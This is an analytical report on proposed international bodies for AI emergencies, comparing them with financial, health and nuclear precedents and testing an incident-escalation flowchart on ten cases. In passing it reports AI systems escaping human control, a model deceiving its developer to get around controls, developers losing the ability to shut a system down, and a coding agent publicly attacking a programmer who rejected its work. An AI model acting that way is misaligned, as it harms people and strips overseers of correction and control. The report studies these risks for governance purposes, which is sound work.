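# International stabilization and emergency-response institutions for AI crises

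## What a stabilization and emergency-response body for AI would do

A stabilization and emergency-response body for AI is a proposed type of international organization. It would look for weak points that could let one AI system's failure spread across borders, warn governments when an emergency begins, and coordinate how governments and companies respond. Most of its advocates draw analogies to institutions that already do this work for banking crises, epidemics and nuclear accidents. As of December 2026, no such body exists for AI.

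A hypothetical case shows what such a body would be for. Suppose a company runs an AI model that hospitals in one foreign country use to sort emergency patients, a bank in another uses to screen payments, and ports in a third use to clear cargo. The company installs a faulty update. The model starts rating urgent patients as minor cases and blocking ordinary payments, and containers pile up at the ports. The company's home regulator can order it to restore the old version, but only if the regulator knows something is wrong. The health ministry, the central bank and the port authority each see only their own problem and start by looking for a local cause. None of them has direct power over the company, and nobody has counted how many essential services depend on the model. One of the three governments, which has poor relations with the company's home state, begins to suspect an attack.

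The night's events are an AI incident, meaning an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. They are also an AI emergency, which is an incident that threatens severe cross-border harm and exceeds what one country can handle. The shared dependence on one model, which existed before the update, is an example of systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through connected systems and disrupts the whole. Legal definitions of an incident differ. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, listed "inconsistent and unclear" definitions first among the problems in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable on AI.

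In July 2024 a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike caused a widespread computer outage. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites that outage when it argues that major AI risks can cross borders and industries.

### Three functions

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the research institute LawAI, sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. The review gives the fifth model, stabilization and emergency response, three functions.

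One task is to manage systemic vulnerabilities by finding the places where an accident could do disproportionate damage and reducing the exposure beforehand. In the invented case, the body would have discovered how much depended on a single model and pressed the hospitals to keep a fallback.

Another function is to give early warning and coordinate the response. Maas and Villalobos include creating common knowledge in this function, meaning that every government knows of the emergency and knows that the others know. For example, a health ministry that hears of blocked payments and stranded cargo elsewhere can stop looking for a fault in its own hospitals, and it can switch the model off without wondering whether it is acting alone.

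The body would also steady relations between states by encouraging them to be open about what they are doing with AI, so that they do not stumble into a military conflict. The government that suspected an attack needs this kind of reassurance. Maas and Villalobos mention a related idea from Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and others, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons. One precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such an agreement would make it easier to tell an accident from a deliberate act. But it would be an arrangement between states with no institution of its own, so Maas and Villalobos put it in a different category.

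It is unclear whether one organization should do all of this. Mapping vulnerabilities is slow work that requires access to companies' customer lists and technical records, while warnings must go out quickly. Helping rival militaries reassure each other requires a kind of trust that financial and health regulators never have to earn.

The precedents divide in a similar way. For work on vulnerabilities, Maas and Villalobos point to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators monitor the global financial system, and to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. For alerts, they cite Interpol's "red notice". They also name two examples that they had not seen anyone apply to AI. These are the public health emergency of international concern, a formal alarm that the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can raise over an outbreak, and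 the notification procedure in the 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents. Both are alarm procedures backed by binding law. Writers on AI had drawn on the continuous monitoring that financial authorities do, but had mostly overlooked institutions where someone must decide whether to sound an alarm.

Standard-setting and enforcement bodies act before an AI system fails or escapes. A coordinating body such as the International Civil Aviation Organization aligns national rules. An enforcement body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with its inspectors, tries to keep a dangerous technology from spreading or being used irresponsibly. A stabilization body assumes that some system will fail or escape anyway. Maas and Villalobos see a likely weakness in this approach, since an international response may come too late.

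The boundary is loose in practice. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed an agency that would enforce a few red lines on AI and give early notice of emergencies. Geoff Mulgan and others want a Global AI Observatory modeled on the UN's climate science panel, whose tasks would include maintaining a standardized incident database. Parts of the emergency function therefore appear throughout the literature, but Maas and Villalobos found only two proposals to list under the model itself. The more detailed is the Geotechnology Stability Board.

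### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, proposed the Board in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The Board would react when dangerous disruptions occur. The essay also proposes a scientific panel to establish facts and an arms-control arrangement, centred on the United States and China, to monitor chips and data centers.

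They call the approach behind all three "technoprudentialism". The word adapts "macroprudential", which describes financial supervision that protects the whole system as well as individual banks. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines it as an effort to identify and mitigate systemic risks from emerging technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation.

Proponents of a crisis body argue that controls on inputs such as chips can slow the spread of dangerous AI systems but cannot stop it, because models are far easier to copy and steal than weapons. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release, and a trained model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to build. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) calls proliferation a "near certainty" and concludes that crisis response is a problem for the global commons. Bremmer and Suleyman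 argue that the worst-governed country or company sets the level of AI safety for everyone, because a single "breakout" model could do untold damage. In climate policy, by contrast, every country's effort adds to the total. Since a regime with gaps would be of little use, theirs would have to cover all the major AI powers and deter them from leaving.

The Board would be "technocratic", like the FSB, and would draw on national regulators and international standard-setting bodies. It would pool their expertise, assess systemic vulnerabilities, and coordinate action to prevent a crisis or keep one from spreading. Bremmer and Suleyman do not specify which countries would hold seats, how the Board would vote, or who would pay for it.

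Financial regulators treat certain banks as systemically important, because they are so large and connected that the failure of one could bring down others, and hold them to stricter rules. Bremmer and Suleyman want the Board to regard the largest technology companies in the same way and to have "a single, direct line" to them. In the invented case, that line would be very useful, since only the company knows who its customers are and what the update changed.

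Bremmer and Suleyman go further and argue that technology companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, with states keeping a final veto over policy. The banking analogy does not support this, because a systemically important bank is supervised and does not sign the agreements between its supervisors. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge the danger that companies will capture their regulators. Suleyman's own company was among the developers that this arrangement would have included.

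The proposal would also give the Board powers that the FSB lacks, since the FSB's recommendations take effect only when national authorities choose to adopt them. The Board would prevent companies from moving business to whichever country has the loosest rules, known as regulatory arbitrage, and from "hiding behind corporate domiciles". It would also take responsibility for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the Board would need "clear authority" to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this amounts to some online censorship. They also imagine China and the United States cooperating against proliferation with "interventionist cybertools". They do not explain the phrase, but it seems to mean breaking into computers to disable a system.

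The FSB advises national authorities, so its record offers little evidence of whether states would accept an international body that can give those authorities orders. The takedown power is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it. If a leaked model spreads within days and governments can do little to stop it, removing the original upload will help only when the Board acts before others have copied the file. Bremmer and Suleyman also do not explain whether the states' veto would extend to a takedown on a state's own territory.

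The deeper difficulty is political, because the Board needs governments to see an AI crisis as a shared loss, as they came to see a banking collapse. According to Eurasia Group, macroprudential governance works largely above geopolitics because everyone recognizes financial stability as a vital public good, and technoprudential governance "would do the same for AI". Yet Bremmer and Suleyman write that Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a zero-sum contest, and that few powerful constituencies want to contain it. Their essay gives reasons why governments should see an AI crisis as a shared loss, but it doesn't show that they do.

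### Foresight, red notices and joint intervention

Other proposals would give an institution less authority or concentrate its authority in a single procedure. The mildest is the Global Foresight Observatory, which Maas and Villalobos take from a paper by Eleonore Pauwels. It would be a platform where governments and others prepare together, technically and politically, for the effects of innovation in several fields, including AI. Such a body might have noticed the dependence on one model years ahead, but it would have had no role on the night of the update.

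Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez proposes international notices about dangerous AI systems, modeled on Interpol's red notices. A red notice asks police forces worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person, and each country decides what legal weight to give it. Under Gutierrez's plan, a permanent secretariat would issue the AI notices with support from outside experts and an information network. A forum of member states would make decisions by supermajority, so that no single government could block them. An arbitration board would hear complaints from member states and from developers who contest a notice. A public warning against a commercial product can ruin its maker, and a secretariat with no appeals process would soon face pressure to stay silent or to warn only about companies without political influence. The other proposals don't address this problem. Because Gutierrez's plan also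 includes enforcement, Maas and Villalobos discuss it mainly under their enforcement model and use only the notice as an example for their emergency model.

The most forceful measures appear in the November 2025 report of the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, which was released as a preprint in November 2026. They and their colleagues find that countries have no mechanism they could activate quickly to halt dangerous research or block a malicious deployment. They propose that once a potentially catastrophic risk comes to light, countries jointly suspend the hazardous research, halt the model's deployment and freeze the related flows of money. Technical experts would handle ordinary risks, and only those with possible systemic effects would go up to ministers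 or heads of government.

The proposal cites as its precedent the emergency committees that meet under the International Health Regulations, the binding WHO rules on reporting disease outbreaks. The comparison holds for the speed of convening and the use of experts, but not for the measures, because those committees give advice and cannot close a laboratory or freeze an account. The proposal also does not settle who would decide that a risk is catastrophic enough to act on. In an emergency that decision comes before all the others, and governments would fight over it hardest if the research in question belonged to one of them.

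### The UN advisory body's retreat

The idea came closest to official endorsement at the United Nations. In October 2023 the Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members, including Bremmer, came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. Its interim report of December 2023, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists seven functions that international governance of AI should perform. The sixth is to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response".

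Their reasons resembled Bremmer and Suleyman's. AI tools spread "at the stroke of a key", they wrote, and could ease access to weapons of mass destruction, strengthen attacks on critical infrastructure, or escape human control. They suggested a "techno-prudential model" similar to central banking and grounded in human rights, a basis the Eurasia Group papers do not mention. They looked to the IAEA and the WHO's disease surveillance as models for incident reporting. Their table of tasks included a collective emergency response capacity with "off-switches and other stabilization measures", but they did not explain what an off-switch would act on or who would control it. The members estimated that this capacity would take thirty-six months to set up, compared with six to twelve for regular scientific assessments. Thirty-six months from the interim report is December 2026.

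The United Nations' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), dropped emergency response from its recommendations. Its seven recommendations were a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The report preferred a light network because of the practical challenges of building larger institutions. It listed emergency response, along with enforcement and verification, among the "harder functions" that the world might need if the risks became more acute.

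Incident reporting survived in a weaker form. At the twice-yearly policy dialogue, states would voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". That wording comes close to the definition of an AI emergency, so the advisory body kept the concept but dropped the mechanisms for handling one. Governments can use a meeting every six months to learn from the faulty update, but not to alert the health ministry on the night itself that the bank and the ports are in trouble too. The scientific panel was to issue ad hoc reports on new risks, which are closer to warnings but would still be produced at the pace of research.

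The General Assembly has since established both the panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The emergency function is still deferred until the risks grow, which in practice may mean until a disaster happens. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) accepts that it may take a crisis to make governments act, and urges them to draft the treaties beforehand.

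## How the financial, health and nuclear precedents work, and how they performed

The financial, health and nuclear arrangements that AI proposals borrow from differ in what governments must report and who decides that an emergency exists. None lets anyone order a government to contain a crisis.

### The Financial Stability Board

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, during the financial crisis, to succeed the narrower Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded in 1999. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), a standing committee monitors the global financial system for vulnerabilities and proposes action to the Plenary, where central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers decide by consensus. The Plenary adopts standards and recommendations, which national authorities write into their own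 rules. Members review one another's progress, and the FSB reports on how well they have kept their commitments. The FSB also runs early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund and helps plan for crises at large firms that operate in several countries.

Under Article 23, the Charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". A country that ignores a recommendation risks a critical report and the disapproval of its peers, but the Charter provides no other penalty. Because decisions require consensus, a single determined member can hold one up. This arrangement suits work that takes years, such as agreeing how much capital banks should hold, but would work much less well for a decision that has to be made overnight.

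The scoring of systemically important banks has more force. Regulators score each large bank, and according to Chatham House, a score above a set threshold automatically triggers closer supervision, planning requirements and a capital surcharge (extra capital the bank must hold against losses). National supervisors impose these measures under their own laws. Because the consequences are automatic, no official has to argue in public, against the bank's lobbyists, that a particular bank is dangerous.

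An AI counterpart could score models by how many hospitals, banks and ports depend on them. But bank supervisors can calculate their scores only because banks must report detailed figures about their business. Someone would first have to collect equivalent figures for AI models, which nobody had done in the hypothetical case of the faulty update.

### The WHO's alarm

Unlike the FSB, the WHO has a procedure for declaring an emergency, set out in the International Health Regulations (IHR). Every country keeps a "focal point", an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When national authorities learn of an urgent health event, they have 48 hours to assess it against four questions: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer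 to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, the country must report even a single case.

The 24-hour reporting deadline starts when the assessment is complete, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can also be slow to report it. The IHR therefore let the WHO act on information from other sources. It must then offer to help the government assess the event. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Before the World Health Assembly amended the IHR in 2024, they said only that the WHO "may" do so. A government that does report gets some protection, because the WHO generally does not share the notification with other countries until it declares an emergency.

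The amended International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). The WHO Director-General decides whether an event meets that definition.

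Under the articles reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the affected government can do little to stop a declaration. States have rarely given an international official this much discretion over a matter so costly to them. The Director-General must consult the government, but if they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for its views and then decides. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country, which may present its case but may not ask for the meeting to be postponed.

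The Director-General has much less power over what happens after a declaration. A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, for example on screening travelers, which the IHR define as "non-binding advice". The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. States are legally required to report an outbreak but can choose whether to follow the WHO's advice about it.

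The 2024 amendments also added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". A PHEIC reaches this level if a communicable disease is spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing all this. The PHEIC must also require rapid action by whole governments and societies. The Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding at this level. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, and any country could reject them beforehand.

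### The alarm in use

An Ebola outbreak tested the amended procedure in May 2026. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the WHO counted eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo as of 16 May. Uganda confirmed two more cases in its capital on 15 and 16 May, both in people who had traveled from Congo. The Director-General consulted the two governments and declared a PHEIC on 17 May, but found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

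He did so before the Emergency Committee had met. The IHR allow this when the affected governments agree with the Director-General, who then needs the committee's advice only on the recommendations. The WHO published interim advice with the declaration. According to its account of the *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the experts met on 19 May and agreed with the decision, and the formal recommendations followed on 22 May. The WHO (2026) updated its recommendations for Congo in late November, after another committee meeting.

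The Director-General acted quickly, within a day or so of learning that the disease had crossed a border, and publicly thanked both governments for their frankness. The weakness was late detection. Eight of the first thirteen samples tested positive, which suggested to the WHO that the outbreak might be much larger than reported. A good alarm procedure cannot make up for late detection, and an AI failure might do most of its damage in the length of time this outbreak went unnoticed.

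During COVID-19, the WHO's emergency declaration had far less effect. It alerted every government but did not get them to act together. When the WHO declared the emergency in January 2020, it at first recommended against any restrictions on travel or trade, but virtually all countries later restricted travel, according to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023). Some of those governments may have been right to ignore the initial advice, since the WHO changed its own recommendations as the pandemic went on.

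Governments have been slow to repair the system since then. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but the WHO (2026) reported that in July 2026 they were still negotiating a central annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The United States has also withdrawn from the WHO, one of several withdrawals that Chatham House believes have undermined existing international institutions. The WHO can still learn about outbreaks in most of the world without American membership. A US withdrawal would do more damage to an AI emergency body, because it would lose dependable access to many of the leading AI developers.

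### The nuclear notification treaty

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is much simpler than the IHR because it creates a duty to report but no process for declaring an emergency. The duty applies when an accident at a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor or a shipment of nuclear fuel, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to, and be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

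The government responsible must then notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow up with more detail, including the suspected cause, the make-up of the release, weather forecasts and any protective measures outside the site. The IAEA passes the first notice on to its members and to other countries at risk, and keeps a list of national contact points that must be available at all times.

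The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no numerical threshold for significance. The country where the accident happened judges whether the duty applies, and neither the IAEA nor anyone else can declare an emergency in its place. Neighbors that disagree can negotiate and, after a year without a settlement, turn to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other country opted out of those procedures when it joined. A court ruling years later may discourage concealment, but it comes too late to guide protective measures such as keeping children indoors.

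The treaty's list of facilities also leaves out nuclear weapons. A separate article lets governments report warhead accidents voluntarily. An AI treaty would probably have a similar gap, since governments are unlikely to accept a duty to report failures in their military systems, even though a government that suspects an attack needs those reports most.

Governments adopted the Convention on 26 September 1986, only five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties, including a few international organizations. Chatham House attributes the cooperation after Chernobyl partly to the IAEA, which already existed and gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a cross-border threat to human life that nobody could ignore.

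Governments that quickly agree to a duty to report may still delay when a report would embarrass them. Neighboring countries have some protection against silence about a radiation release because they can measure the radiation themselves. In 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government had announced the accident. A failing AI model leaves no comparable trace for other countries to measure.

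### Three crises and four conditions

Chatham House examined when a crisis leads governments to build lasting institutions, rather than whether these procedures work as written. It studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, using published research and interviews with experts.

The financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. Extensive reforms followed, including the creation of the FSB, the scoring of large banks and the Basel III rules on bank capital. Chatham House notes that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries, which had suffered from the crisis, had little say in the new rules.

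WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It encrypted files at about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, and some other trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening the attack began by buying a web domain. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million and the world economy an estimated $8 billion.

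After the attack, Britain reorganized its handling of cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack helped governments clarify that hospitals should not be targeted, but it led to very few new arrangements because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Countries set their own policies, from voluntary measures in Sweden to strict "zero-COVID" in China. Chatham House treats the pandemic as the failure that AI governance must avoid, because even a disaster of this size left few lasting mechanisms for handling the next one.

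From these cases Chatham House extracts four conditions for success:

- **Symmetric harm:** the crisis hurts all the major powers at once, so none of them gains from it.
- **Existing institutions:** organizations with the relevant skills are already in place.
- **Agreed facts:** governments and experts accept the same account of what is happening.
- **Concentrated authority:** someone whom others regard as legitimate can decide quickly.

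In its view, the response to the financial crisis met all four conditions and the response to COVID-19 did not.

These conditions are plausible, but Chatham House derived them from the same three crises it chose to illustrate them, and three cases are too few to show which of the four conditions mattered. Its classification of COVID-19 is also debatable, because the virus hurt every major power and the WHO already had a binding treaty, a network of national offices and an alarm procedure. Chatham House replies that the WHO was weak and lacked means of enforcement, but the FSB cannot enforce anything either. In 2008 the decisive institutions were national central banks and treasuries, which had money and emergency powers, and this probably made more difference than any international body did.

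The financial crisis is also weak evidence that the FSB can manage an emergency, since governments created the FSB in response to that crisis. Its predecessor, which had existed since 1999, did not prevent the crisis.

### Would an AI crisis meet the conditions?

The faulty update would probably not cause symmetric harm. It would hurt the countries whose hospitals, banks and ports bought the model, while the company's home state may be unaffected and rival developers may gain customers. A simultaneous failure of several major AI providers, which Chatham House also considers, would come closer to the shared losses of the 2008 financial crisis.

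Institutions for responding to AI crises exist only in part. Several countries have AI safety or security institutes (AISIs), government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and these already collaborate on research. They have the kind of technical knowledge that Britain's cyber authority used during WannaCry, but not a central bank's money or emergency powers.

Whether governments could agree on the facts would depend on the type of failure. In 2008 regulators understood fairly well how losses passed from one bank to another. After a faulty update, the company could compare the old and new versions of the model and perhaps identify the fault within hours, much as engineers could identify the flaw behind WannaCry. If a model instead began acting on its own, for reasons its developers could not explain, governments might argue for months about the cause. They would also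 have to rely on the company's records, which a suspicious government might not believe.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, so authority over the model is highly concentrated. But foreign governments might not accept that a private company, or the one state with legal power over it, should decide when their hospitals lose the service. Nobody has that kind of control over an open-source model.

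An AI failure within a single well-regulated sector therefore has the best chance of a coordinated response. Chatham House similarly argues from WannaCry that narrow technical crises allow faster coordination than broad disruption does. But it also concludes from the financial crisis that economic crises hitting all the major powers offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance. If both are true, governments may build lasting institutions only after a failure too big for experts to handle.

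### The FSB's own work on AI

Banking is the clearest example of a sector that already has rules and institutions, and the Financial Stability Board has begun to deal with AI there. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on twelve sound practices for AI. In August it published a letter from its chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors.

Bailey's most immediate concern about frontier models, the most capable AI systems, is that they could make cyberattacks more dangerous. According to the FSB's (2026) summary of his letter, he urged governments to prioritize support for the safe release and deployment of these models. He told financial firms to make sure that they can recover from an attack and that their outside technology suppliers are resilient too. Bailey also warned that optimism about AI, combined with high share prices and heavy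 borrowing by investors, could worsen a fall in the markets. This risk comes from the money invested in AI and would exist even if the models worked perfectly.

In the invented case, the FSB's members would be well placed to deal with the blocked payments. They could find out which other banks use the same model and press those banks beforehand to keep a fallback. The members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and the FSB has regular contact with about 70 more, so people who already know one another could pass on a warning quickly.

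The hospitals and ports would be outside the FSB's remit, and if the faulty update had reached only the hospitals, the FSB would have had no reason to meet. The developer would also be mostly outside its remit, because financial supervisors have power over banks and usually reach a bank's technology supplier only through the bank. Bailey's appeal for safer model releases is limited in the same way, because he sent it to finance ministers and central bankers, and in most governments other officials are responsible for AI. The FSB has promised only to consider what it can do "within its mandate and expertise".

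## Deciding when an AI incident becomes an international emergency

Unlike the FSB, which never has to declare an emergency, a body that warned governments about AI would have to decide which incidents deserve a warning. Its escalation criteria, the tests for passing an incident up to the international level, have to let it act before there is proof of mass harm, because waiting would often miss the best chance to contain the failure. They also have to exclude routine chatbot errors, or officials would learn to ignore the warnings.

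*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for escalating AI incidents, arranges them in a flowchart and tests them on ten real incidents. Most of the team worked at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and one member was from The Future Society.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

The flowchart has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident requires international coordination. "Alert" means that other countries need information or that an affected country needs help. "Discard" means that no international response is necessary, though national authorities may still act. The assessor answers eight questions in order:

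1. Was AI a cause of the incident? A confident "no" leads to a discard. If the evidence is unclear, the assessor keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. Is the incident in scope? The team proposes no exclusions of its own but defers to those in existing law, such as the EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems.
3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without confirmed containment, and a developer's loss of any confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Any of these leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt yet.
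4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor adds up the harm and treats them as one. The earlier incident must fall within about 30 days if the systems share a component, 60 days if people used them in similar ways, and 90 days if different models independently behaved alike.
5. How bad is the harm? The assessor checks that it belongs to one of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and rates it on a five-level scale. Level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") leads to escalation.
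6. Does the spread of the incident call for international coordination? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if containing it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Other spread across borders leads to an alert.
7. Has an incident that is no longer spreading done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, the assessor escalates it.
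8. Was it a near miss? If the harm would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, the outcome is an alert. The assessor discards everything else.

The third question follows the IHR's short list of diseases that countries must always report. The principle that an official can raise a concern before anyone has confirmed the cause also comes from the IHR. The fourth question follows the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms and requires those firms to add up related incidents over six months.

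The team considered 27 possible criteria. One of the criteria it rejected was whether anyone intended the harm, because investigators rarely know the intent early on. Leaving out intent would help in the hypothetical case of the faulty update, where one government suspects an attack. That government could pass on a warning without first settling whether its suspicion was right.

The fifth question in the flowchart is probably too loose, because severe harm leads to escalation even if it stays within one country that can cope with it. A shorter summary by the same team also requires the harm to cross borders, which fits the idea of an AI emergency better.

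The faulty update would qualify for escalation by the sixth question at the latest, because it caused harm in three countries. But nobody could answer that question until someone noticed that the hospitals, the bank and the ports all used the same model. Gomez and colleagues accept that matching incidents across companies usually requires a central body with access to all their reports. Their criteria therefore depend on part of the institution they are meant to alert already being in place.

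### Ten incidents

For each incident, the team asked whether the flowchart would have led to escalation, at which question, and on what evidence. They then changed some details to see which changes would alter the result. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert, and the team discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
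| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualized deepfakes | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A Russian-linked network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
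| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No established link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause of the attack |

The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which the role of AI was clear, such as the espionage campaign. But the test cannot show how often the criteria give the right answer, because the team chose the incidents, answered the questions and judged the results, and nobody independent had decided beforehand which incidents deserved an international response. The team acknowledges that other assessors might answer differently. Some of the ten cases also overlap, since the planted propaganda was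 part of the Russian influence campaign. The test is more useful for finding where the criteria fail.

One such case is harm that builds up from many small acts. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. The team would have rated a single image at level 2 or 3, too low for escalation, but under the fourth question it could assess all the images together.

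Gomez and colleagues give conflicting reasons for the escalation. One passage attributes it to the combined severity of the images, but their detailed results rate that severity at only level 3 and attribute the escalation to harm in many jurisdictions. The second account is more plausible, because they also found that the severity scale barely registers distress or loss of dignity and takes no account of whether victims are children. The evidence of harm abroad came from investigations that regulators in twelve jurisdictions had already opened, so an alarm that depends on such evidence will give those regulators little new information.

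Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end and occurs wherever people use them, so the sixth question would call for escalation every day. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis or mania. Usually no one can tell whether a particular person would have become ill without the chatbot. Constant escalation would be useless, but if governments ignored the harm, they would not notice if it grew worse.

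The team's solution is modelled on banks, which always lose some money to fraud and raise the alarm only when losses rise above an agreed level. An AI body could likewise respond to an unusual increase in harm. Companies would first have to measure the same harms in the same way, which they do not do now. Anthropic, for example, reported that fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations showed severe "disempowerment potential", a category that only partly overlaps with OpenAI's. Without a common standard, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

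In the ricin case, Indian police arrested a group in November 2025 over an alleged plot to use the poison. One of the accused was a doctor with some knowledge of toxicology, and no public evidence showed that anyone had used AI. The team therefore discarded the case at the first question. If a chatbot had given expert help with the poison, the third question would have led to immediate escalation. The result depended entirely on chat records that only the police and OpenAI might hold. Discarding the case also seems to conflict with the team's own rule that an assessor should keep unclear cases open. The team asks whether the flowchart needs a "hold for investigation" outcome. It clearly does for a suspected biological or chemical weapon, since a wrong discard could do far more harm than a few days of inquiry.

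The military case was the most severe of the ten, but the team discarded it because existing laws exclude military systems. The team suggests that a future version at least record such incidents and refer them to someone else.

### What the law counts as serious

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the kind of harm it leads to: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not set a numerical threshold for "serious".

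California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers of these models must also report some less harmful incidents, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. Even if nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

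DORA takes a middle course. A computer failure at a financial firm counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses set thresholds. These include affecting more than 10 percent of clients or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting two or more EU countries, or costing more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these figures in its own records. AI developers could count affected users the same way, but they usually cannot see what happened to a patient their model rated wrongly.

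Gomez and colleagues found four design patterns that cause rules like these to miss incidents. The most dangerous is waiting for confirmed harm. A company that discovers a theft of its model weights may never learn what the thief did with them, yet SB 53 does not require it to report the theft alone. Both laws also apply to incidents one at a time, and neither specifies when a series of small incidents must be reported.

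Some thresholds are too vague to use in a hurry. An engineer on duty at night cannot determine whether a model's output amounts to an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The team wants lawyers and engineers to agree beforehand on signs that a company can measure. Another fault, which the team's own flowchart shares, is treating continuous harm, such as the psychological harm from chatbots, as a single event.

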